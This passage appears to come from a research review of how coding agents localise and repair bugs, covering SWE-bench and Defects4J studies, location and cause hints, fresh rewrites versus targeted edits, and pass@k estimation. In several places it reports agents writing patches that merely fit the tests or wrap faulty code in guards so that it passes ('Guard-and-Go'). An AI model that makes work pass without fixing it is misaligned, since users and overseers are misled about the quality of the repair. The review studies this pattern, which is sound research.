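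Memory may explain some of this, since an agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 13% of those tasks without execution and 14% with it. The check is fairly weak because SWE-bench had already published the same tasks in 2023, and the model solved few tasks to compare.

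### Where passing patches make their changes

Since the free loop produces no list of suspected locations, researchers usually compare the agent's edit with the reference patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues did this for OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. A patch matched at the file level if it edited every file the developer had edited, even if it also edited others. They applied the same rule to functions and to separate blocks of changed lines. The ranges below cover the three agents on both benchmarks.

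| The patch covers every one of the developer's… | Passing patches | Failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| files | 92–97% | 59–81% |
| functions | 21–34% | 14–27% |
| blocks, exactly | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| blocks, with differences of up to five lines | 9–13% | 2–10% |

A patch seldom passes the tests unless it edits the file that the developer changed to fix the bug. But most failing patches edit that file too, so finding it is weak evidence that an agent understood the bug.

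The function figures imply that at least two thirds of passing patches left out a function that the developer had changed. Some of these will be good repairs made elsewhere in the same file, for example in a function that calls the faulty one. But the exact numbers are doubtful. Xia and colleagues applied almost the same rule to an earlier version of SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that 54.3% of its SWE-bench Lite patches covered the developer's functions. For a later version with Claude Sonnet 4, the counts from Majgaonkar and colleagues give 30% of all patches, passing and failing. A newer model is unlikely to have become so much worse at finding functions, so the two teams probably identified edited functions differently. The safer conclusion is only that passing patches match the developer's functions much less often than they match the developer's files.

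### Passing repairs that leave out the developer's files

Nashid and colleagues studied 404 bugs for which the developer's fix had at least two separate blocks. Of these, 372 came from Java projects in Defects4J and 32 from Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They counted a bug as localised if the agent's patch compiled and edited every file in the developer's fix, even if it also edited other files. They counted a bug as repaired if no test failed after the patch.

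| Agent | Model | Bugs localised | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 267 | 375 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 304 | 353 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 199 | 174 |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 163 | 109 |

Claude Code repaired 108 more bugs than it localised, so at least 108 of its passing repairs missed one or more of the developer's files. Two of the bugs it localised were not repaired by any agent, which raises the minimum to 110, or 29% of its repairs. The same calculation for Codex gives a minimum of 56.

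These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nashid and colleagues' statement in the same paper that localisation is "necessary but not sufficient" for repair, and that an agent that misses a buggy file cannot produce a correct fix. If a correct fix had to edit every file the developer edited, at least 110 of Claude Code's 375 repairs would be incorrect despite passing the tests, and its 92.8% repair rate would be far too high. Elsewhere, they accept that a valid repair may involve different files, so the statement is untrue of their own measure.

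A bug in the Java library Commons Codec shows how the measure can be too strict. The program could crash when it compared two results and one was missing. The developer removed one file, added a safe comparison method to a second, and called the new method from a third. Claude Code wrote the missing-value checks directly in the third file. According to Nashid and colleagues, both patches fix the bug, but Claude Code's patch counts as a failure to localise it.

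Other passing patches may be workarounds. On the Java bugs, the agents had scripts for running the tests that exposed the failure, so they could keep editing until those tests passed. Nashid and colleagues say it remains unclear how many patches are equivalent to the developer's and how many merely fit the tests. They also suggest, without giving a count, that some broad edits in the right file happen to remove the defect. That would be closer to regenerating the code than to making a targeted edit.

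For other bugs, the missing file did matter. A fix to the Closure compiler had to change how three files represented the names of object properties. Claude Code changed two of the files, and all 12 of the original failing tests passed, but two new tests failed because the third file still expected the old representation. With a weaker test suite, this incomplete repair would have counted as a success.

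Most of the gap probably comes from fixes like these, which span several files. Developers changed several files to fix 138 of the 404 bugs, and Claude Code repaired 123 of those 138. All 110 repairs in question could be among these 123, with the agent editing only some of the files the developer changed. The totals therefore don't show that Claude Code often repaired bugs from a completely different place, let alone that it repaired 110 bugs without understanding them.

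The weaker agents had the opposite problem of editing all the right files but failing to fix the bug. This happened to Qwen Code at least 54 times, as it localised 163 bugs and repaired only 109. For one bug in the astronomy library Astropy, three of the four agents found the right files and converted the input from bytes to text at the start of a function. But they didn't update the comparisons further down, and the original test kept failing.

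### Keeping the old line and adding a condition

An agent can also reach the right function and leave the line that the developer removed. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call this deletion avoidance. The following version of the profit loop is an example:

```python
    for price in prices[1:]:
        if lowest > 0:
            best = max(best, price - lowest)
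        else:
            best = max(best, price + lowest)   # the old fault
        lowest = min(lowest, price)
```

This version passes all three original tests and works for any list of positive prices. But some prices, such as wholesale electricity prices, can be negative. If the prices are -2 and 3, the correct profit is 5, but this version returns 1 because it still runs the faulty line.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared patches from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all running in the OpenHands scaffold. They looked at 197 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that all five models had solved and in which the developer had removed some code, counting replaced lines as removed. The models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the removed lines, and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%. They removed only 44.6% to 51.6% of the same lines.

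Some of the lines that developers removed were not faulty, and a different repair might have a good reason to keep them. For every model, the patch for the median solved task included all the developer's deletions. The low totals therefore come from a minority of tasks in which the models kept many of the lines that the developer deleted.

The researchers then had a language model classify what the agents had done instead. In 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%), the agent kept code that the developer removed, adding a condition or bypass around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern "Guard-and-Go". In its most common form, as in the profit loop, the new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for everything else. An agent that writes such a patch has usually found the right area and may know exactly which input causes the failure, but the patch gives less reason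 to think that the agent knows why that input fails.

To see whether newer models still did this, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks whose fixes relied heavily on deletion and added a check that a particular piece of old code was gone. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made 136 attempts. The original tests passed in 63.2% of them, but only 41.9% also passed the new check.

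That drop of 21.3 points means that about a third of the passing patches on these tasks kept code that the developer had thought it necessary to remove. It doesn't measure how many repairs were wrong. The check searches the source code for the old lines and never runs the program, so it rejects a sound repair that keeps them. The researchers also deliberately chose deletions that the existing tests did not cover.

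Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply failing to find the code. They collected 200 edits from real projects in which the developer had only deleted lines, in at least three separate places per edit. They gave each model the complete file and a short request describing what to remove. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% of its edits correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.0%. Explicitly telling the models to delete the code rather than work around it changed their scores by no more than 2.5 points.

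Giving the models the exact lines helped much more, by 6.5 to 31.5 points depending on the model. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5%. It left in code it should have removed in just 3% of tasks. In another 16.5%, it removed everything it should have but made the edit wrong in some other way, mostly by deleting neighbouring code or adding something new.

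## Whether knowing the location helps an agent repair

In the deletion experiment, knowing the exact lines was almost enough, since the models only had to remove them. In an ordinary repair, the agent must also work out what is wrong at a location and what to write there instead. Researchers have measured the value of the location alone by adding it to the bug report and counting how many more bugs the agent repairs. Agents that choose their own steps gain little, even when the location is right. An explanation of the failure usually helps more, although in some experiments the explanation came from a model that had seen the developer's fix.

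### Six localisers, with and without

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using six localisers that rely on language models. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca work from a bug report and ran on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL work from a failing test and ran on the 854 bugs in Defects4J. The repair agent was mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The agent ran with three inexpensive models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

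With each model, the agent attempted every bug once without a hint and once with each of the three localisers' lists of suspicious locations. Nothing else changed, and the agent could still read and edit any file. This produced 16,248 trajectories.

Because the same agent attempted the same bugs each time, Shi and colleagues could compare the results bug by bug. Only bugs whose outcome changed between the two runs give any sign that the hint mattered. These are gains, which the agent repaired only with the hint, and losses, which it repaired only without it. With LocAgent's list, Luna had 16 gains and 23 losses, so its pass rate fell by 1.4 points. If the hint made no difference, each of those 39 bugs would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption, which is about one in three.

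Pass@1 fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of localiser and model, with changes ranging from a fall of 4.45 points to a rise of 0.40. Two of the falls looked significant on their own, but neither did after Shi and colleagues corrected for making 18 comparisons.

The results are good evidence that the lists did not help much, but weaker evidence that they hurt, even though 17 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall. The comparisons are not independent, because each run without hints serves as the baseline for three localisers, and one lucky baseline run would make all three look harmful. Each setting also ran only once.

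### Bugs that are easy to find are easy to fix

A less careful comparison would have made localisation look valuable. These are Luna's results with AutoFL on Defects4J:

| AutoFL's list | Bugs | Pass rate without the list | Pass rate with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method in first place | 538 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Correct method lower down | 98 | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| No correct method | 216 | 63.0% | 62.5% |

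The agent did equally well on the same 538 bugs with and without the list, so the difference of almost 17 points in the last column is not evidence that a correct first answer helped. In all 18 settings, the bugs whose location the localiser correctly ranked first were also repaired more often when the agent had no list. This is probably because a clear error message or a named function makes a bug easier both to find and to fix.

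When the first location listed was correct, the pass rate changed by only -2.56 to +1.71 points, depending on the setting. Lists with no correct location lowered the pass rate in 16 of the 18 settings. The largest drop was for Luna with OrcaLoca, from 60.4% to 48.1% on 106 bugs whose lists had no correct location.

### What the agents did with the lists

The lists could do little to help because the agents usually found the right files without them. The agents opened a file the developer had changed in 88.6% to 99.4% of cases without hints and 87.1% to 99.6% with them. Among trajectories that reached such a file, agents with hints first opened it earlier on average in all 18 settings, by 0.11 to 2.04 steps.

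Shi and colleagues also read 40 of the trajectories without hints. In 30, the agent began by searching for a name it had been given. In seven, it opened a file the bug information pointed to, and in three it guessed a class name from the test's name. The agent usually read more code before editing, and in 13 cases it changed its mind about where the fault was.

Some lists contained none of the developer's files. The agent started with a file from such a list in 34.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. Whether it later found one of the developer's files depended heavily on the model. On Defects4J, DeepSeek found one after 88% to 95% of these false starts and Luna after 83% to 91%, but Gemini after only 35% to 49%. In one of the successful cases, a bug in the Java testing library Mockito, the agent followed the function calls from the suggested code to the faulty assignment.

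A shorter search also saves tokens during the repair, where the agent used fewer in 16 of the 18 settings. Including the localiser's own tokens, though, the total rose in 13 settings. With OrcaLoca, Luna's repairs used 129,600 tokens per task instead of 138,700, but the localiser brought the total to 318,700.

### More than one right place

A location scored as wrong can still be a good place for the repair. Shi and colleagues read 40 trajectories in which the localiser's list contained no correct location. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed.

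The profit function shows how this can happen. The reference patch changes the plus sign to a minus. Another repair leaves that line alone and stores the lowest price as a negative number:

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    lowest = -prices[0]
    best = 0
    for price in prices[1:]:
        best = max(best, price + lowest)
        lowest = max(lowest, -price)
    return best
```

This version works on every list that the reference patch handles correctly, although the variable's name is now misleading. A localiser that identified the two lines it changes would score zero against the reference patch.

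Such differences are common. Shi and colleagues compared passing patches that the same model wrote for the same bug. The patches changed different lines in about two fifths of cases. They changed different files in 11.6% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 9.9% on Defects4J.

These percentages cannot be read directly as error rates for localisation scores, because two patches can change different sets of lines and still share some, and a lenient score would accept a shared location. Some of the patches may also be wrong in ways that the tests missed. But a strict score that requires every line or block in one developer's patch will penalise some localisers for pointing to the site of a different repair that works. The same problem affects the counts of agents that reached or missed the "right" file.

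In 20.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 28.8% of the Defects4J bugs, the reference patch only adds lines, so it contains no existing line for a localiser to name. Which existing line counts as the nearest is then a matter of convention, and two reasonable scoring rules could choose different lines.

### Pipelines that cannot look elsewhere

Better localisation helps more when the repair system cannot correct an early mistake about where the bug is. Agentless, for example, cannot look beyond the three files it first selects. In *BLAGENT*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) replaced this selection with their own localiser and left the later steps unchanged. BLAgent rewrites the bug report as two searches, one for names in the code and one for the faulty behaviour. A language model then inspects and ranks the files these searches return.

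Using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, BLAgent put a correct file first in 78.6% of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. Agentless then repaired more bugs under each of its three methods for choosing a final patch:

| How Agentless chose its final patch | Bugs repaired, own file selection | Bugs repaired, BLAgent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Most common patch | 83 | 102 |
| Also running existing tests | 86 | 108 |
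| Also running generated reproduction tests | 96 | 115 |

These are the best results from three runs of each system. Compared run by run, the net gain varied from 6 to 19 bugs.

Al Mamun and Uddin also checked whether the additional repairs came from better file selection. Over the three runs, Agentless made 92 repairs with BLAgent's files that it did not make with its own, and in 40 of those cases its own selection had missed the correct file. It made 55 repairs only with its own files, and BLAgent had missed the correct file in two of those cases. Al Mamun and Uddin describe this as a direct causal link between localisation and repair. That is a reasonable conclusion for the 40 cases. In the other 52, Agentless had found the correct file itself, so random variation between runs may explain many of them.

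An agent that chooses its own steps could have kept searching in those 40 cases. This probably explains much of the difference from Shi and colleagues' results, though the models and localisers also differ.

Having the right file was often not enough for Agentless to repair a bug. Al Mamun and Uddin examined 177 failed patches from one run with BLAgent, and in 158 cases the correct file was among the three selected. The most common error was choosing the wrong function (44.6% of the failures), followed by the wrong line (26.6%). In another 18.1%, the location was right but the new code was wrong. Locations were judged against the developer's patch, so some of those counted as errors may have been workable.

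In trying to repair one Django bug, the model edited code near line 309, but the fix belonged near line 229. Al Mamun and Uddin corrected the line number by hand and ran the repair again, and the model wrote a correct patch. The first attempt evidently failed because the location was wrong, though a single case does not show how often correcting the location would work.

### Perfect locations and stated causes

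To remove the effect of localisation errors, Shi and colleagues gave Luna hints taken from the developers' patches. One hint named the files the developer had changed, and a more precise one named the functions or classes. Another described the cause of the failure. An agent wrote these descriptions after reading the bug report, the faulty code and the developer's patch, and was instructed not to say where the bug was or how to fix it.

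| Tasks | No hint | Files | Functions or classes | Cause | Functions or classes, plus cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Same tasks, location clues removed | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, 480 tasks | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 221 bugs | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

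On the original SWE-bench Verified tasks, Luna failed 133 times without a hint and 119 times when given the right functions or classes, so not knowing where to look explained only a small share of its failures. Giving it only the cause of the bug reduced the failures to 111, and giving it both hints reduced them to 100.

The difference of eight tasks between the location hint and the cause hint is too small to show which is better. Each condition ran only once, and adding LocAgent's list changed the outcome of 39 tasks in one direction or the other. The advantage of both hints together is more convincing because it also appears on the modified reports and on SWE-bench Multimodal, where the bug reports include images.

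Knowing the location helped more when the bug report contained fewer clues to it. Shi and colleagues had an agent rewrite the SWE-bench Verified reports to remove direct clues to the location while keeping the description of the behaviour. Without hints, Luna's pass rate fell by only five points, although it used about a third more tokens. Naming the right file added 4.0 points with the rewritten reports, compared with 0.8 with the originals, and the combined hint added 13.0 points, compared with 6.6. With the combined hint, Luna did about equally well on both versions of the reports.

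SWE-bench Pro was the exception. The location hint beat the cause hint there by only two bugs. More clearly, adding the cause to the location brought no improvement. A short description of the cause may do less to guide a repair that involves several files, and the developers' patches on SWE-bench Pro changed an average of 3.85 files, compared with 1.25 on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment did not test this explanation.

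### Whether a cause gives away the fix

A description of the cause can contain the repair without mentioning a location or giving an instruction. An accurate description of the fault in the profit function would be that the function adds the lowest earlier price to the selling price instead of subtracting it. A programmer could write the patch from that description. When the fault is a single wrong operator, a correct explanation is hard to give without implying the correction.

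If a bug report leaves two reasonable behaviours open, the developer's patch also shows which one the developer chose, and the tests probably require that one. If a model has seen the patch, its description of the cause may reflect that choice. Shi and colleagues' cause hints may therefore have improved repair more than a diagnosis based only on the report and the code could.

On the modified reports, however, adding the right functions or classes to the description of the cause raised the pass rate from 75.4% to 81.4%, so the description alone had not made the location obvious in every task. Luna still failed about a fifth of the tasks on both versions of SWE-bench Verified when it had both hints.

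Tamoyan and colleagues tested diagnoses from a model that had not seen the patch. Their localiser, SHERLOC, returns each suspicious location with a finding that covers its relevance, the root cause, a suggested solution, and related code and tests. For the SymPy function that crashed on (2*x)/(x-1), the finding was that a statement used a variable outside the block that defined it, so the variable was undefined for any input without spaces. The suggested solution was to move the statement into the block. That is almost a complete repair, which shows that a good diagnosis can reveal the fix even when the model that wrote it has not seen the patch.

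The researchers gave SHERLOC's findings to SWE-agent and OpenHands, each running with five open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, they also tried findings from unrelated tasks and findings by GPT-5.2, which had seen the developer's patch. These are the pass rates with SWE-agent:

| Repair model | No finding | Finding from another task | SHERLOC's finding | Finding written with the patch in view |
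|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 33.8% | 49.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 40.2% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 43.2% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 89.2% |

SHERLOC's findings raised the pass rate by an average of 4.39 points over the ten combinations of model and scaffold. Five combinations improved significantly, and one, MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands, got significantly worse. The paper's headline gain of 5.95 points is a less useful guide to practice because it takes the better of two results for each combination, and in one of the two, a judge that had seen the developer's patch rejected bad findings.

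The three weaker models gained the most, perhaps partly because the findings told them where the bug was. Qwen3-Coder-Next found a correct file by itself in 56% of tasks, compared with 88% for SHERLOC. Tamoyan and colleagues removed parts of the findings, but every version kept the locations, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the location. Qwen3-Coder-30B did about as well with the locations and suggested solution (51.2%) as with the locations, explanation and cause (50.8%).

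Good diagnoses, like good locations, were more common for easy bugs. In one combination, the agent repaired 75.9% of tasks with the highest-rated findings and 20.0% of tasks with the lowest-rated ones. But even without any findings, the pass rate was 74.8% on tasks whose findings were rated at least 4 out of 5, and 38.5% on the rest. Providing the findings raised the first rate to 80.4% and lowered the second to 31.3%, so most of the difference between the two groups existed without them.

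The findings that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the patch helped much more. MiniMax-M2.5 reached 89.2% with them, whereas Luna, which started from a similar pass rate, reached 80.0% with Shi and colleagues' location and cause. The models and scaffolds differ, but the comparison suggests that Shi and colleagues' instruction to leave out the fix limited how much the hints revealed.

### Diagnoses from test runs

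An agent may name the right place without being able to trace how the failure happened. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports this in microservice systems, which are programs made of many separately running parts. Across 5,000 trajectories, agents that found the correct location often left gaps in their accounts of how the fault had spread between services.

Smytzek and colleagues built a system, FORECAST, that gives a repair agent information about this process. It runs the failing tests and a selection of passing ones, and records which conditions held, what values variables had, and which functions called which. It then looks for features that are common in failing runs and rare in passing ones. To score a feature, it uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

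score = (F₁P₀ − P₁F₀) / √((F₁ + P₁)(F₁ + F₀)(P₀ + P₁)(P₀ + F₀))

F₁ and F₀ are the numbers of failing observations with and without the feature, and P₁ and P₀ are the same for passing observations. A condition that holds in two of two failing observations and one of four passing ones scores 6/√72, or 0.71. A perfect separation scores 1. FORECAST produces a "cause chain" from these scores without using a language model. It normally keeps up to ten features that score at least 0.6, puts them in order of execution, and adds the chain to the bug report.

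For the calculator that adds when it should subtract, the chain includes the fact that the failing run called the subtraction code from the multiplication code, which no passing run did. The chain doesn't include the faulty line, because a passing test that calculates 1 − 0 also runs that line and gets the right answer. The agent can follow the chain to the subtraction code, but it still has to notice the wrong operator.

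Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with five repair systems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the systems together repaired 70.9% of tasks when they had the chain and 48.5% when they did not. With Qwen3.5, the figures were 56.1% and 31.2%. All five systems improved significantly with both models. To find out which information mattered, the researchers then replaced the chain with other hints for two of the systems, using Qwen3.5:

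| Added to the bug report | Tasks repaired by mini-SWE-agent | Tasks repaired by RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of three runs) | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| Chain from another task | 119 | 54 |
| Locations from the chain | 125 | 66 |
| Ten most suspicious methods by Ochiai score | 126 | not tested |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| Chain in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Full chain (average of three runs) | 198.3 | 173.0 |
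| Full chain, plus failing tests and their output | 234 | not tested |

The locations alone provided only 9% of the full chain's benefit for mini-SWE-agent and 12% for RepairAgent. The chain also helped almost as much when none of its locations were in a file that the developer had changed. With Haiku, the gain was 20.7 points on those tasks and 23.7 on the others. This is the best evidence in these experiments that information about how a program fails helps an agent more than a list of locations.

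However, FORECAST produced the chains from the developer's tests, and the same tests then graded the patches. For a bug report without a failing test, someone would first have to write a test that reproduces the failure. For mini-SWE-agent, the tests' output alone provided 40% of the chain's benefit. Access to the tests cannot explain the whole improvement, because RepairAgent could run them with or without the chain, and the chain still helped it more than it helped any other system. Smytzek and colleagues also checked whether the chains revealed the developer's fix. Four contained a condition or value closely connected with the changed code, but none included the new behaviour.

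A cause chain is also not a full diagnosis. FORECAST shows that the features in a chain distinguish failing runs from passing ones, but it does not show that each feature causes the next. In a sample of 100 successful repairs, about half of the chains contained nothing close to the fault, so the agent had to work out the explanation from indirect evidence.

One of the researchers compared those 100 patches with the developers' fixes and judged that 88 behaved the same way. The other 12 passed the tests but missed part of what the developer intended. The extra information had little effect on the size of the edits. On tasks that an agent solved both with and without the chain, the median number of changed lines differed by no more than two.

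## Why a rewrite can pass without a diagnosis

Knowing where a bug is and what causes it helps an agent correct existing code, but an agent that writes new code may need only a description of what the code should do. For example, the version of the profit function that adds up day-to-day price changes would be the same whether the old loop had a wrong sign, a wrong starting value or no fault.

Some repair benchmarks give the model a description of what the program should do. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* supplies the original task statement along with the faulty program, and most of its tasks come from collections that test whether models can write programs from scratch. *InspectCoder* (2025), which presents a repair system built around a debugger, contrasts function repair, where the requirements are explicit, with SWE-bench, where the agent has to infer them from a bug report.

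### How many diagnoses a pass rate implies

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses a share d of its tasks and passes the tests on a share r of those. On the remaining tasks it has no correct diagnosis, but it still passes a share g of them by rewriting the code. Then:

pass rate = d·r + (1 − d)·g

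Solving for d gives (pass rate − g) / (r − g). In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex had a pass rate of about 76% on programs with planted single-line faults. If the agent repairs 95% of the faults it diagnoses, the same pass rate fits very different amounts of diagnosis:

| Share of undiagnosed tasks that pass anyway (g) | Share of tasks diagnosed (d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 |
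| 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.76 | 0 |

The value of d also depends on the value assumed for r. If the agent repaired only 80% of the faults it diagnosed, d would be 0.95 with g at zero and 0.80 with g at 0.60.

A value of 0.60 for g is plausible for short programs. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave 378 short Python problems to three small models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With no faulty code to start from, the models solved 57%, 60% and 71% of them respectively at the first attempt. The tasks in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* are harder, but the models it tests are also much stronger.

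A program that an agent cannot diagnose is probably also harder than average for it to write, so g should be lower than the agent's overall success rate at writing programs. The model also leaves out the size of the edit. An agent that finds the fault and then rewrites the whole function anyway still counts towards d, so low edit precision does not necessarily mean a low d.

### A fresh attempt against an edit in the right place

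*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compared rewriting with targeted editing on the same failures. Three open-weight models (26 to 32 billion parameters) each wrote one solution to every problem in three collections of short Python tasks. The 488 solutions that failed the full test suites became the faulty programs for the experiment, so the faults were the models' own mistakes, not planted bugs.

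Jha then tried to localise each fault with the Ochiai formula, but the tests that a user would see gave a usable location for only 44 failures, or 9.0%. In 212 cases the program passed all of these visible tests and failed only hidden ones, so there was no failing test to work from. In many others, the most suspicious lines covered too much of the function to be useful. When Jha added tests that a working repair tool would not have, the number of failures with a usable location rose to 177.

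On these 177 programs, each model made 16 attempts of three kinds. For a fresh attempt, the model received only the original problem and wrote a whole new solution. For a localised edit, Jha removed the most suspicious lines, usually just one, and the model filled the gap using the code on either side. The third kind was like a localised edit, except that the gap was at a random place elsewhere in the program.

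A localised edit might succeed because the location is right, or because almost any small change has some chance of fixing a nearly correct program. The random gap is a control for the second possibility. If location matters, localised edits should do better than edits of the same length at random locations.

| Kind of attempt | Attempts that passed all tests | Programs repaired within 16 attempts | Attempts that reproduced the failed program |
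|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution | 10.1% | 27.8% | 10.2% |
| Edit at the suspicious lines | 4.4% | 6.8% | 48.9% |
| Edit at random lines | 1.1% | 1.1% | 41.4% |

The location probably mattered. Localised edits repaired eleven programs that random edits did not, and the reverse was true of only one. However, the difference was not significant for any individual model, and Jha calls the result suggestive.

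The advantage of starting again was clearer. Fresh attempts repaired 40 programs that localised edits did not, while the reverse was true of only three. The difference was significant for two of the three models. The third, Gemma 4, did slightly better with localised edits, though that could easily be chance. Jha added a fourth model, Mistral Small, which passed on 11.9% of fresh attempts and 0.6% of localised edits.

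A fresh attempt uses more tokens than a localised edit, an average of 371.1 compared with 21.7. All 16 localised edits together use slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt, but they repaired only 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt repaired 10.1%. Localised editing was the better choice only when the token limit was too small for one fresh attempt. This comparison excludes the computation needed to read the prompt, which would count against the localised edits because their prompts include the rest of the program.

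Almost half of the localised edits were useless because the model put back exactly the code that Jha had removed. The same model had written the surrounding lines, and they led it to repeat the mistake. This would probably happen less often with a planted fault. If someone blanked out the faulty line of the profit function, a capable model would very likely write a minus sign, because the rest of the function is correct and the model did not write the incorrect plus sign.

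The repeated code does not explain the whole difference. Among attempts that changed the program, 11.3% of fresh solutions passed, compared with 8.5% of localised edits. When Jha widened the gap from typically one line to five, exact repetition fell to less than 5% of attempts, but localised edits still did worse than fresh solutions.

These results are good evidence that a model can repair its own failed program without a diagnosis, since a fresh attempt uses neither the old code nor the failure. They are weaker evidence against targeted repair. The failing tests determined where the gap went, but the model had only the surrounding code to fill it from. A coding agent can also read the failing input and the expected answer, and edit several places. On the 44 programs where the visible tests could localise the fault, the two methods were close, at 12.4% for fresh attempts and 10.7% for localised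 edits.

### Retrying with and without the failed program

Verma's experiment tested what happens when the model sees the failure. After a wrong first answer, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. In one, it received only the original problem again. In the other three, it received its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

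| Model size | First attempt only | Problem only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model gained 18.3 points over no retry when it retried from the problem alone and 12.2 points when it retried with the test output, so the gain came from having more attempts. The test output was not significantly better than the bare notice at any model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between fresh retries and the best condition was too small to be meaningful, although the written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

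Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When the prompt included the model's failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it included only the problem. The longer prompt does not seem to be the cause, because adding solved examples of other problems made no measurable difference.

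Anchoring hurt stronger models less. Verma compared six configurations from two model families. The weakest solved 20.1% of problems at the first attempt and lost 13.8 points when it saw its failed program instead of starting afresh. The strongest solved 70.9% and lost 1.9 points. Six small models are a poor basis for predicting how a frontier model will behave, but the trend suggests that a strong agent loses little or nothing by reading its failed code.

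İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on harder cases with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 290 cases was a problem on which a model had already failed the visible tests eight times. The model then had four new attempts under each condition:

| What the model received besides the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it had failed | 26 |
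| The failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

Giving the model only the failed program was again worse than giving it nothing. Unlike Verma, İşcan found that real test results helped. The model solved 26 cases with them and 11 with the same number of generic bullet points. That finding is not very stable, since the difference went slightly the other way in a separate sample of 60 cases.

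Each condition led to 26 solved cases, but only six cases were solved under both. Test results may help with different problems from those that fresh attempts solve. But with so few successes, two rounds of fresh attempts might also have solved quite different cases.

İşcan treats anchoring as a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Showing the failed program also tripled the prompt's length, and the experiment did not separate the two changes. Verma's solved examples are some evidence against prompt length as the cause. Both studies used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and the same collection of Python problems, though İşcan kept only problems that a model had repeatedly failed.

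### Why more attempts help less than they should

An agent that can run tests may try one solution after another until something passes. For a single task on which each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance per attempt would then have a 19% chance after two attempts and a 65% chance after ten. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making a model's answers more varied, uses this formula for a single problem. The formula gives the wrong answer when p is an average over many problems. Fresh attempts in Jha's experiment succeeded 10.1% of the time, so the formula predicts that 16 attempts per program would repair 82% of the programs. They repaired 27.8%, about what three attempts would achieve if every program had the same 10.1% chance.

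The error comes from treating all problems as equally hard. Suppose a model has a 36% chance per attempt on 28% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is about 10%, but 16 attempts per problem will solve nearly all of the first group and none of the second, or about 28% of the total. Attempts are correlated across the whole set because a failed attempt makes it more likely that the model can't solve that problem.

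Researchers avoid this error by calculating the success rate for each task before taking an average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the standard method. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include a successful one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The method still assumes that the attempts at each task are independent. Anchoring breaks that assumption, because a retry that closely copies the previous program will usually fail for the same reason.

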